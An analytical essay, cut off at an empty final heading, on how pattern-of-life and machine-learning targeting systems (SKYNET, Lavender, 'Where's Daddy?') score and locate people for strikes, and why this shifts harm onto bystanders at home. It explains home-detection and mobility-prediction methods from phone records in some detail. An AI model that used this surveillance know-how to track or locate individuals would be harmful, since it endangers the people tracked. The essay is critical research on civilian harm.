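# How optimizing for detectability in behavioral targeting systems increases unmodeled harm

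## Pattern-of-life targeting and the decisions it feeds

Behavioral targeting uses records of what people do, such as phone calls, car journeys and meetings, to work out who a person is and where to find them. Armies and intelligence agencies use it to choose people to kill or capture. Since the early 2000s, it has grown from analysts watching drone video into software that can sort whole populations. Besides the risk of mistaken identity, the method can endanger others even when the identification is correct, because a person is usually easiest to find at home, where other people live too.

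During its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, Israel carried out air strikes on Iranian nuclear scientists. L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'*, a summary of an investigation by the Washington Post and PBS Frontline, describes how Israeli intelligence cut a list of 100 scientists to about a dozen and built a dossier on each one's work, movements and residences. One of them was Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber. The first strike hit his Tehran home while he was out and killed his 17-year-old son. Days later, at about 1:15 a.m., a second strike killed Saber at his father-in-law's house in the northern town of Astana Ashrafiyeh, where relatives had gathered to mourn the boy. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 14 civilians killed alongside him and 33 injured, and notes that Israeli officials had not commented on that strike. The Jerusalem Post reports Israeli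 security officials as saying they took all possible measures to limit civilian casualties in the campaign as a whole. The Washington Post and the investigative site Bellingcat confirmed 71 civilian deaths in five of the campaign's strikes.

L'Orient Today credits the dossiers to decades of espionage and mentions no ranking software, so the case is not evidence about any algorithm. It still isolates the problem, because the Israelis knew whom they wanted and both places they looked for him were family homes.

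### Named targets and signature strikes

A pattern of life is a record of a person's or place's routine, built from surveillance and used to infer identity, intent or future location. When an agency already knows who a target is, analysts use the pattern to predict where that person will be. In a signature strike, the pattern also has to justify the attack. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* defines these as strikes on people of unknown identity whose behavior fits a certain pattern over several days of observation. The Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency* (2019) mistakenly equates pattern-of-life analysis with signature strikes, but the analysis is also used on known people. Israel had a file on Saber's movements and knew exactly who he was.

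The American drone program outside declared battlefields began on 3 November 2002, when a CIA drone in Yemen fired on a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner of the USS Cole bombing. An analyst had recognized his voice on an intercepted call. Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, calls this a signature strike because the CIA did not know who else was in the car, but by the definition above it was a strike on a named man with unknown companions. According to Gregory's *Dirty Dancing* (2016), the program reached Pakistan in June 2004 and targeted al-Qaeda's leaders first, then Taliban commanders and alleged drug traffickers, then foot soldiers, and finally people whose names nobody knew.

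Until 2008, the CIA's rules in most cases let it kill only people on an approved list, according to officials quoted by Cloud in *Rules expand CIA drone use*. That year the Bush administration secretly allowed it to strike unnamed suspects based on pattern-of-life analysis, and President Obama kept the rule. ProPublica counted more than 50 reported strikes in Pakistan in 2009 and roughly 120 in 2010. Zenko writes that Obama also authorized signature strikes in Yemen in April 2012.

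The US government never published a list of what counted as a signature. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the varied examples that officials had given reporters, which included assembling a car bomb, travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, and armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials described stricter criteria for Yemen, such as signs of a plot against Americans. They generally defended the strikes by saying that drones often watched for days before firing, and that people's actions over time made the threat clear.

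Watching for days takes a lot of analysts, and in 2017 the Pentagon began handing part of the work to software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes Project Maven as an effort to combine feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text to detect threats, run pattern-of-life analysis and track targets. The military took it to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The total number of strikes Maven has aided remains classified, though Hudson (2026), citing Reuters, writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that it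 supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The most far-reaching use of such software is to score everyone in a territory, as Israel's Lavender system did for most of Gaza's people, according to intelligence officers who had used it.

### Five decisions between data and strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made by Airwars with the AI Now Institute, breaks an AI-assisted attack into six stages, from sensors to post-strike assessment. Its story is fictional, but its makers say the technology in it is in use today. The attack involves five decisions, which affect harm to bystanders more than the equipment does.

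| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the stage maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a person | Call records, contacts, posts, camera sightings | A suspicion score, and a yes or no at some threshold | Resemblance to known members of the group |
| Choose place and time | Phone locations, addresses, daily routine | An address and an hour | Locatability |
| Estimate bystander harm | Video of the site, type of building, choice of weapon | An expected number of civilian deaths | Officially accuracy; under pressure, the chance that the strike can proceed |
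| Approve | Identification, location, harm estimate, value of the target | Permission, refusal or a request for rework | Military gain, within whatever limit on harm applies |
| Assess the result | Mostly video from after the strike | A damage report | Knowledge of the effect on the enemy |

In the Airwars scenario, an algorithm rates every resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, using calls, online contacts and sightings near a base. A man called Christo gets a seven, which is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. A score like this measures how closely someone's data resemble those of known members, not what the person has done.

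Locatability is the system's estimate of the probability that a given person is at a given place at a given time. It does not account for who else is there. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" software, which officers said alerted operators when a listed man entered his family home, belongs to this stage. Planners can still consider bystanders when they choose when to strike. In Yemen in 2002, the women in al-Harithi's group had got into a second car before the CIA fired on his, and an unnamed US official said the CIA would not have fired otherwise. Zenko reports that a member of the Senate intelligence committee later wondered what would happen next time if the women got into the same car.

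*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), which analyzed more than 1,300 of the US military's assessments of civilian casualty reports from Iraq and Syria, found that planners often worked backwards from the estimate of bystander harm they needed, when they should have been forecasting that harm. Before a 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, targeting staff spent hours reworking the plan to make the estimate "executable", in the words of the US Air Force's chief of targets, who called this standard practice in that war. The final estimate was zero civilian deaths, but a military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians had died.

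Who approves a strike depends on the theater and the period. PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List* recounts that in August 2010 CIA director Leon Panetta announced he would personally approve every strike in Pakistan. In Iraq and Syria, approval depended partly on a cap on expected civilian casualties, called the non-combatant casualty value. Only strikes expected to exceed the cap needed higher approval. The target's classification also mattered. In one case that Hathaway and Khan describe, planners were about to bomb a house listed as sleeping quarters for fighters when they saw three children on the roof. The next day's paperwork included the children but relabeled the house as a weapons factory. That made it a more valuable target, which could justify the strike without higher review, and the strike went ahead.

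After a strike, the military films the site to see whether it has hit the enemy effectively, and this assessment is meant to inform later strikes. But Hathaway and Khan found that nobody was routinely assigned to look for civilian harm. Unless someone outside the unit files an allegation, the planners of the next strike may learn nothing about harm to bystanders in the last one.

### What the objective leaves out

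At each stage, people or software pursue a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers or users want. Commanders say they want, roughly, military advantage with as few civilian deaths as possible, but resemblance and locatability are much easier to compute. A side effect is any effect of an action that is not its purpose, and the most important one here is harm to bystanders.

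Unmodeled harm is harm that the objective omits or includes only through an estimate that misses much of it. If H is the harm a strike does and Ĥ is the harm counted in the decision, the unmodeled harm is H − Ĥ whenever that is positive. At Hawija, Ĥ was zero, so every civilian death was unmodeled. If the planners had forecast 70 deaths and gone ahead, the same deaths would have been modeled and accepted. That might be just as wrong, but it would be a different failure and need a different remedy.

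Suppose, for illustration, that the data give a man a 0.9 probability of being at home with five relatives at 2 a.m. and a 0.6 probability of being alone on a certain road at noon. A ranking by locatability puts the house first. Choosing the house raises the probability of finding him by 0.3 but exposes five more people to the blast, whom the ranking does not count. If an analyst has spotted one relative and enters an expected toll of one, the estimate still omits the other four.

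### Three failures that look alike

After a bad strike, reporters and officials tend to speak of a mistake, as if there were only one kind.

Attackers sometimes misidentify their target. In August 2021, a US drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in Kabul after eight hours of pattern-of-life analysis (Airan, 2025, *Operational Errors and Civilian Casualties*). The New York Times found misidentification in only 4 percent of the cases that the military deemed credible, but it was a major factor at 17 percent of the sites the paper's reporters visited (figures reproduced in Hathaway and Khan).

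The harm estimate can also be wrong when the target is correctly identified. In March 2017 US aircraft struck a building in west Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers on its roof. The snipers were there, but the planners did not know that at least 101 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors. Explosives inside the building brought it down on them. Failures to detect civilians played a role in a fifth of the cases in the Pentagon's documents. At the sites the Times visited, they played a role in 37 percent of the credible cases and accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths and injuries.

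A strike can also target the right person in a setting where it harms others, as happened with Saber on the second night. Such a strike can kill the target's family even if every entry in the file is accurate. Errors about location are also especially dangerous when the strike is on a home, because the rest of the household is likely to be there even if the target is not. Saber's son died that way. Hathaway and Khan found at least four strikes in which the presence of a "high-value individual" had justified the risk to civilians, but the individual turned out to be absent or to have survived. In one of them, in Mosul in 2016, the US military assessed that it had killed four civilians. Its target, the Islamic State recruiter Neil Prakash, turned up alive months later at the Turkish border.

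These failures overlap in practice but have different remedies. Better identification reduces attacks on the wrong person, and longer observation may improve a harm estimate. Neither would have protected Saber's relatives, which would have required planners to pass up the surest opportunity to strike or to weigh the people in the house heavily against taking it.

International humanitarian law has a duty that bears on each failure. Distinction forbids attackers to target civilians or strike indiscriminately, and Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) point out in *Rethinking the Drone War* that a person whose identity is in doubt counts as a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", so it depends on the harm estimate. Precaution, set out in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol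 I to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. Of the three duties, precaution applies most directly to the choice between striking a man at his house and striking him on the road he drives to work.

### How much the evidence can bear

Most public knowledge of the criteria for signature strikes comes from anonymous officials. When several of them describe the same rule to different newspapers, the rule probably existed. Their casualty figures deserve much less trust. In 2010 officials told Cloud that strikes had caused fewer than 30 civilian casualties since the expansion in Pakistan, a claim that Cloud called impossible to verify. The definition of a civilian also helped keep the figure low. Administration officials later told the New York Times that the government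 in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence cleared them after death.

Internal records are better evidence of how planners reasoned than public statements are. Khan obtained the 1,300 casualty assessments by suing the Pentagon, and they contain admissions that no press release would. The assessments are poor evidence of how many people died, because the assessors relied almost entirely on video, often only seconds or minutes long. When Times reporters went to the sites, they found nearly twice as many civilian deaths and injuries as the military had acknowledged. Leaked papers have similar strengths, but they have the added problem that somebody chose which ones to leak.

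Site visits give the most reliable count of the dead, but they are rare. Khan could find the exact point of impact and interview survivors in only 35 instances. Groups such as Airwars can assess far more strikes by collecting local news, social media and official statements, and their totals can be several times the official ones. By January 2019 the Pentagon had acknowledged 1,190 civilians killed in Iraq and Syria since 2014, according to the Soufan Center, while Airwars put the figure at 7,200 or more. Remote counts reflect the biases of their sources, which for the strike on Saber were largely Iranian officials and regional media. Their death tolls ranged from nine to fifteen, and Airwars lists Saber's own civilian status as "contested".

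A military's admission of civilian deaths can usually be treated as a minimum. In a 2026 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two US strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Denials are less reliable, because the US military has often rejected reports of civilian deaths that site visits later confirmed.

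## How behavior becomes a suspicion score

Software that scores people works much like a spam filter. Its operators give it examples of what they want to find, and it compares everything else with what those examples have in common. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a tool of this kind "for finding new terrorists", which the Israeli military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology.

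Analysts first give the software records of people they already believe to be militants. The software reduces each person's data to features, which are measurable facts such as how often someone changes phones, and learns which combinations are common among these people and rare among everyone else. It then scores each person in the population by how well they fit those combinations. Finally, someone chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a candidate for attack. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer told his audience, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

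In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, described a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. His examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Sariel wrote that people choose the first features and the machine finds others on its own over time. None of these behaviors is hostile in itself. They are useful only if militants show them much more often than other people do, and a war can change that. Within months of October 2023, almost everyone in Gaza had left home, and one officer told +972 that Palestinians in wartime "change phones all the time". If Lavender used features like Sariel's, it was applying them to a population where civilians had begun to show those behaviors too.

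### Learning without confirmed negatives

A spam filter learns from messages people have marked as spam and messages they have kept. An intelligence agency has only a list of presumed members and a wider population about whom it knows little for certain, because nobody has verified who is not a member. Engineers call training on such data positive-unlabeled learning, and Human Rights Watch identifies it as the method in the Unit 8200 talk.

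The simplest approach is to treat all the unlabeled people as non-members. For ranking, this does less damage than one might expect. If the known members are a random sample of all members, then for a person with data *x*,

P(known member | *x*) = *c* × P(member | *x*),

where *c* is the share of all members whom the agency already knows. Software trained to separate known members from everyone else estimates the left-hand side. Since *c* is the same for everybody, sorting people by that estimate also sorts them by their probability of membership. But turning the score into a probability requires a value for *c*, and so a count of all the members, including the ones nobody has found. Without that, a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant.

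The random-sample condition is also doubtful, because agencies know only the members they have noticed. An officer told +972 that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The known members were therefore probably more senior than most of the people the software was supposed to find.

Testing such a system is harder than training it. When an unlabeled person gets a high score, the score may be wrong or the person may be a hidden member of the group, and the training data cannot show which. To measure precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the group, someone has to investigate a sample of them by other means.

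### SKYNET and its error rates

The most detailed public record of such a system is a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning* describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan by scanning about 55 million phones for owners who "behave similarly" to known couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a more complete copy of the slides, gives the number of features as 80. A second NSA presentation, quoted by The Intercept (2015), lists some of the behaviors that interested the analysts: round trips from Peshawar to Lahore, overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent swapping of SIM cards, and phones that only receive calls.

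The NSA had seven known courier phones. Its analysts held out one at a time, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one among random Pakistani phones, which they assumed belonged to non-targets. They set the threshold low enough to catch half of the couriers and reported the false-alarm rate, the share of random phones the software would flag at that threshold. Their first method compared each phone with the couriers' average and had a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18 percent. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

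Even these low rates produce many false alarms. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) points out that 0.18 percent of 55 million people is about 99,000. The best rate, 0.008 percent, still gives 4,400. Suppose Pakistan had 100 al-Qaeda couriers. At that threshold the software would find 50 of them among some 4,400 other people, so about 1 percent of the list would be couriers. With 1,000 couriers it would be about 10 percent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When almost nobody belongs to the group, even a very small share of everybody else can make up most of the list, though the same false-alarm rate would be excellent in a search for something common.

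The 0.008 percent figure is also shaky. With seven test phones, catching half means catching three or four, so the result depends on where a few phones happened to rank. The analysts also kept only the extra training numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns, and travel is one of the things the software measures. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, calling the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the software.

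The scores did carry some information. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected in a random draw. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The overlap is evidence that SKYNET's scores matched earlier suspicions, which could themselves have been wrong, and it doesn't explain the other 479 phones.

One high scorer was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. A phone that the analysts wrote was probably his scored highest of all those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide called him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes from him, so his job involved travelling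 and calling much as a courier would. SKYNET may have measured that resemblance quite accurately. The label "member" seems to have come from somewhere else, since Zaidan already had a number on a US terrorism watch list, for reasons the NSA declined to explain.

The SKYNET slides present an experiment in finding couriers, who are valuable to an agency alive because they can lead it to someone else. The CIA found bin Laden's house by tracking one. Some press coverage went well beyond the documents and suggested that SKYNET had killed thousands of innocent people. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets alone and much more likely that such analysis was one source among several. Even that use is serious, given that "we kill people based on metadata," as former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014.

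### Lavender as its users described it

The six officers who spoke to +972 all served during the war in Gaza and had used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

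At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had picked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the machine had chosen someone. The remaining human check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

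A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said, "In a day without targets, we attacked at a lower threshold." Superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets. When the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, B. said, the machine began to flag civil defense workers and police officers, who help Hamas govern but pose little danger to soldiers.

Some of these errors came from the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defense workers. If the training examples include rescue workers, the software treats their calling and movement patterns as signs of militancy and raises the scores of other people with similar patterns. A manual check that uses the same loose definition will count those people as correctly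 identified.

Lavender also flagged militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. But according to B., most of its mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb that person at home with his family.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) denied to the Guardian that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. The military gave +972 a similar answer and denied that any kill list existed.

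These accounts partly agree. A database that combines intelligence sources could easily include a score, and in the 2023 talk the Unit 8200 officer also insisted that people make the final decisions. But the officer described software that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, which is very hard to reconcile with a denial that the military tries to predict who is a terrorist. NZ Herald also describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that produces a percentage score. On balance, the evidence that Israel had a scoring system is strong.

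How officers used the scores is less certain. The military says its rules require independent checks, but a unit under pressure could have ignored them, so this statement does not rebut what the officers said about practice. But the figures of 37,000 people and 90 percent come only from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the military has seen the sample. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems.

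### What happens when the threshold drops

If 10 percent of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people, but this estimate is rough. With a sample of 300, for example, a true rate anywhere from about 87 to 93 percent could produce a result of 90 by chance, so the number wrongly marked could be roughly 2,500 to 5,000. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. Most importantly, the 90 percent figure describes the list as it stood when the army drew the sample. If the threshold was lower when the list reached 37,000, the share of errors was probably higher.

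Precision can fall quickly as the threshold for suspicion is lowered. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people belong to the armed groups, and that the scores of members and non-members form two bell curves of equal width, with averages 3.2 standard deviations apart. Software that separated the groups this well would be very good. A high threshold would flag half of the members and 0.07 percent of everyone else. A medium threshold would flag 67 percent of members and 0.3 percent of non-members, and a low one would flag 81 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members.

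| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Length of list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 1,600 | 16,600 | 90% |
| Medium | 20,100 | 6,800 | 26,900 | 75% |
| Low | 24,300 | 22,700 | 47,000 | 52% |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and with other inputs the numbers would change. The direction would not, as long as members tend to score higher than non-members. In general, if *b* is the share of the population who are members, *t* the share of members flagged and *f* the share of non-members flagged,

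precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is only 1.3 percent, so each extra tenth of a percentage point on *f* adds about 2,270 wrong names.

Lowering the threshold adds people who are much less likely to be members than the average person on the list. Going from high to medium adds about 10,300 people, slightly more than half of whom are not members. Going from medium to low adds another 20,100, and only about one in five is a member. An army that has already struck its highest-scoring targets and lowers the threshold to find more is targeting these added people. B. described that situation when he said that his unit had run through its targets very quickly. On such days, in this example, an officer who trusted the machine because it was "90 percent accurate" would be wrong about half the time or more.

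If Gaza had 30,000 members, as in the example, a list of 37,000 names could not be 90 percent right, because at least 7,000 of the names would be wrong. For both reported figures to hold for the same list, at least 33,300 people in Gaza must have counted as operatives, and how many people counted depends on how loosely the army used the word.

The law does not set the threshold. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Just Security notes that, at the time of the SKYNET reports, the US Defense Department denied in its law of war manual that customary law contained any such presumption, arguing that it might demand more certainty than war allows.

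### The wrong man on the phone: Takhar, 2010

A suspicion score is assigned to a phone or an account before it is linked to a person. In September 2010, US special forces in Afghanistan linked a phone to the wrong person, though no one has reported that they used scoring software. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) reconstructs the case from interviews with survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the unit responsible.

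The unit used statements from a detainee in US custody to identify one of his relatives, Muhammad Amin, as the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar province, then mapped the phones around him. According to emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), which quotes Clark's report at length, Amin had been calling a certain number, and the analysts came to believe that he had started using that number's SIM card himself. The phone actually belonged to Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was now working as a parliamentary candidate's agent.

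On 2 September an air strike hit Amanullah's party on the campaign trail. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports that villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believe the strike killed ten civilians, including Amanullah. Two days later the NATO-led force announced in ISAF Joint Command's *Senior Taliban military commissioner captured in Takhar* (2010) that a "precision air strike" had killed Muhammad Amin. Clark's investigation later found Amin alive in Pakistan, where he gave an interview. The military maintained that Amin and Amanullah were the same man.

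*Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes a senior special forces officer from Clark's report, who said that the unit was not tracking names but "targeting the telephones". The mistake could survive because, once the analysts had assigned the SIM card to Amin, they put whatever they learned from it about Amanullah into Amin's file. Clark blames the near-absence of human intelligence. Amanullah was a public figure in the middle of an election campaign, and Afghan officials who knew him could hardly believe that anyone had taken him for an insurgent.

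The same weakness applies to the phones that Hamas members passed to relatives. A better score would not have helped in either case, because the phone really had belonged to a militant or was in contact with one. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is an unreliable stand-in for a person, especially in war, when people may have to change devices and numbers quickly.

### The wrong meaning: Datta Khel, 2011

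Analysts can also misread what a group is doing. On 17 March 2011, a US drone attacked a jirga, a traditional assembly for settling disputes, in the Datta Khel area of North Waziristan, Pakistan. The men were discussing mining rights at a local chromite mine. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013) places the strike in an open field near the bazaar, on the second day of talks. Survivors told researchers from Stanford and New York University that they were sitting in two large circles about 12 feet apart.

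From above, parts of the meeting would have fitted a militant pattern. Dozens of men had gathered in a region full of militants, and some of them carried guns. A handful were allegedly militants. But Airwars reports that the armed men included tribal policemen, who were there because the government was helping to resolve the dispute. One of the dead, Haji Babat, had been a tribal policeman for seven or eight years, and his son told Airwars that neighbors regularly brought him their problems. People who live among armed groups may also have to include them in a local settlement, so a mine contractor could sit with a militant at such a meeting without being a fighter.

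AP counted 42 dead, four of them Pakistani Taliban. Airwars estimates that up to 38 civilians and 11 Taliban were killed. Pakistan's president, prime minister and army chief all publicly condemned the strike, while the CIA continued to claim that it had killed no civilians.

A mistaken reading may not fully explain the strike. According to news reports cited by Airwars, the US ambassador tried to stop it but the CIA's director overruled him, and a US official called the strike retaliation for Pakistan's imprisonment of an American named Davis. If these reports are true, anger may have lowered the standard of proof, as the demand for targets later did in Gaza. The CIA has not released the intelligence behind the strike, so there is no way to tell how much the decision relied on the pattern.

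### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats that it accuses of smuggling drugs. On 30 November 2026 it killed six people in the Caribbean in the 73rd strike it has disclosed. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites two counts of the campaign's dead, at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from the news agency UPI. The military called the six "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities. It said the boat was on an established trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed its involvement.

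The military's public descriptions of these strikes resemble those of signature strikes, but whether they qualify depends on two facts that the government has not made public. The first is whether the military knows who is on board before it fires. Its silence about names afterwards suggests that it often does not, but it could be withholding them. The second is what the "confirmed intelligence" consists of. If it is mostly the route and the type of boat, the strikes fit the definition closely, with drug smuggling replacing militancy as the behavior that makes people targets. An informant's tip or an intercepted call about a particular cargo would be a different kind of evidence, even if the crew remained anonymous.

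Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, treats everyone killed in the first year of strikes as a civilian. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, notes continuing doubts about whether the strikes are lawful. In at least one case, the pattern may have fitted people whom smugglers were exploiting. Turse reported in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) that a senior Pentagon official had admitted a strike may have killed victims of human trafficking. The article raises the question of why a boat running drugs would have had so many people on it.

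## Why people are easiest to find among bystanders

An air strike requires a name, a place and a time. Phone records can supply the place and time because most people's movements repeat. Whenever someone makes or receives a call or text, the network logs a nearby tower, and within weeks the log shows roughly where that person sleeps and works.

González, Hidalgo and Barabási (2008), in *Understanding individual human mobility patterns*, used such logs to follow 100,000 phone users for six months. The chance that someone would return to a place peaked 24, 48 and 72 hours after they first appeared there. People spent 40 percent of their time in their two favorite places and divided the rest among 5 to 50 others. One user mapped in the paper was near one tower in 96 of 186 reports and near a second in 67.

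The simplest way to turn a log into a forecast is to count. If a phone has been near the same tower at 3 a.m. on 18 of the last 20 Tuesdays, the system can estimate its locatability there at 3 a.m. next Tuesday as 0.9. The best-known estimate of the highest accuracy any forecasting method could reach is 93 percent, based on hourly phone locations of 45,000 people. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. In the same records, guessing each person's usual place for that hour of the week was right about 70 percent of the time. Accuracy was highest at night, at about 90 percent, when most people were at home, and lowest around lunchtime and between 6 and 7 p.m., when many were on the move.

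### Staying put and moving on

The 93 percent ceiling depends on entropy, which measures how uncertain a person's next location is to someone who knows their history. A blind choice among 64 places has an entropy of 6 bits, and a coin toss has 1 bit. The typical phone user in the sample had only 0.8 bits. If *S* is the entropy and *N* is the number of places a person visits, the highest possible success rate, Π, satisfies

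*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the person will be in the most likely place. The last term is the uncertainty about which other place they will be in if they are not there. With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, Π is about 0.93.

The original calculation allowed people to jump from anywhere to any place they had ever visited. Smith and colleagues later counted only the places that people could reach in one step, which lowered the ceiling on predictability to 81 to 85 percent, according to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016). Having fewer options lowers the ceiling because the entropy comes from the data and stays the same. When that entropy is spread over fewer wrong places, the equation balances only if the person is away from the most likely place more often.

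Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, raised a more basic objection, using phone locations from 604 participants in a study of students in Copenhagen. At about the same resolution as the original work, guessing that a person was still where they had been an hour earlier was right 88 percent of the time, and the ceiling on accuracy was 95.5 percent. Most of the predictability therefore came from people staying put. When the analysis ignored time spent in each place and considered only where people went next, the ceiling fell to 71 percent, and a simple method based on the current place was right 40 percent of the time.

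Phone data are good for establishing that a man is still where he was an hour ago, but much worse for predicting where he will go next. Planners who want to strike him on a road therefore have to forecast his movements or follow him live, while those who strike him at home can wait until he arrives and count on him to stay. He is likely to stay longest at night.

### Inferring a home from the night

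A system that works this way must know where each person lives. The usual rule places a person's home near the tower where their phone is most active at night, say between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. In *Evaluation of home detection algorithms on mobile phone data*, Pappalardo, Ferres and colleagues (2021) tested this rule and many variants on 65 employees of the phone company Telefónica in Santiago, Chile, who had shared their real addresses. They found that a small fraction of a person's records could be enough for a reasonable estimate, but that the result depended heavily on the rule. With only call records, pairs of rules picked the same tower for just 35 percent of people on average.

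de Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*, ran a much larger test with detailed smartphone locations. They found that people were most likely to be at home between midnight and 6 a.m., on weekdays and weekends alike. Among 4,599 people who had reported where they lived, their software identified the right home for 93 percent, or 97 percent on a stricter setting that gave no answer for nearly two people in five. Workplaces were harder, with at most 88 percent correct. In a second group of 500 people, tracked during the pandemic year of 2020, accuracy for homes was only 72 to 88 percent.

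War disrupts routines even more than a pandemic does, though people may still settle into new habits quickly. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people's movements were still up to 85 percent predictable, according to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*. But a list of home addresses from before the disaster would have been badly out of date. *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software* (2026) notes that rules that infer homes from night-time locations may be biased for people with irregular schedules, which probably describes many fighters. If a fighter often sleeps at his brother's house, such a rule could mistake that house, where another family lives, for his home.

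Tower records are also too coarse to identify a building. The towers in the study by González and colleagues each covered about 3 square kilometers on average, an area that would hold about 20,000 people at Gaza's average population density. To narrow that area to a single house, an army needs GPS data, an address register or some other source.

Members of a household tend to keep the same hours. De Sojo and colleagues found that daily patterns of being at home were generally independent of age and gender. Their data cover only people with smartphones, but young children are unlikely to be out at 3 a.m. Because families share these routines, the hour when a man is easiest to find is also the hour when the most people are likely to be in the house with him.

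### How Where's Daddy? worked

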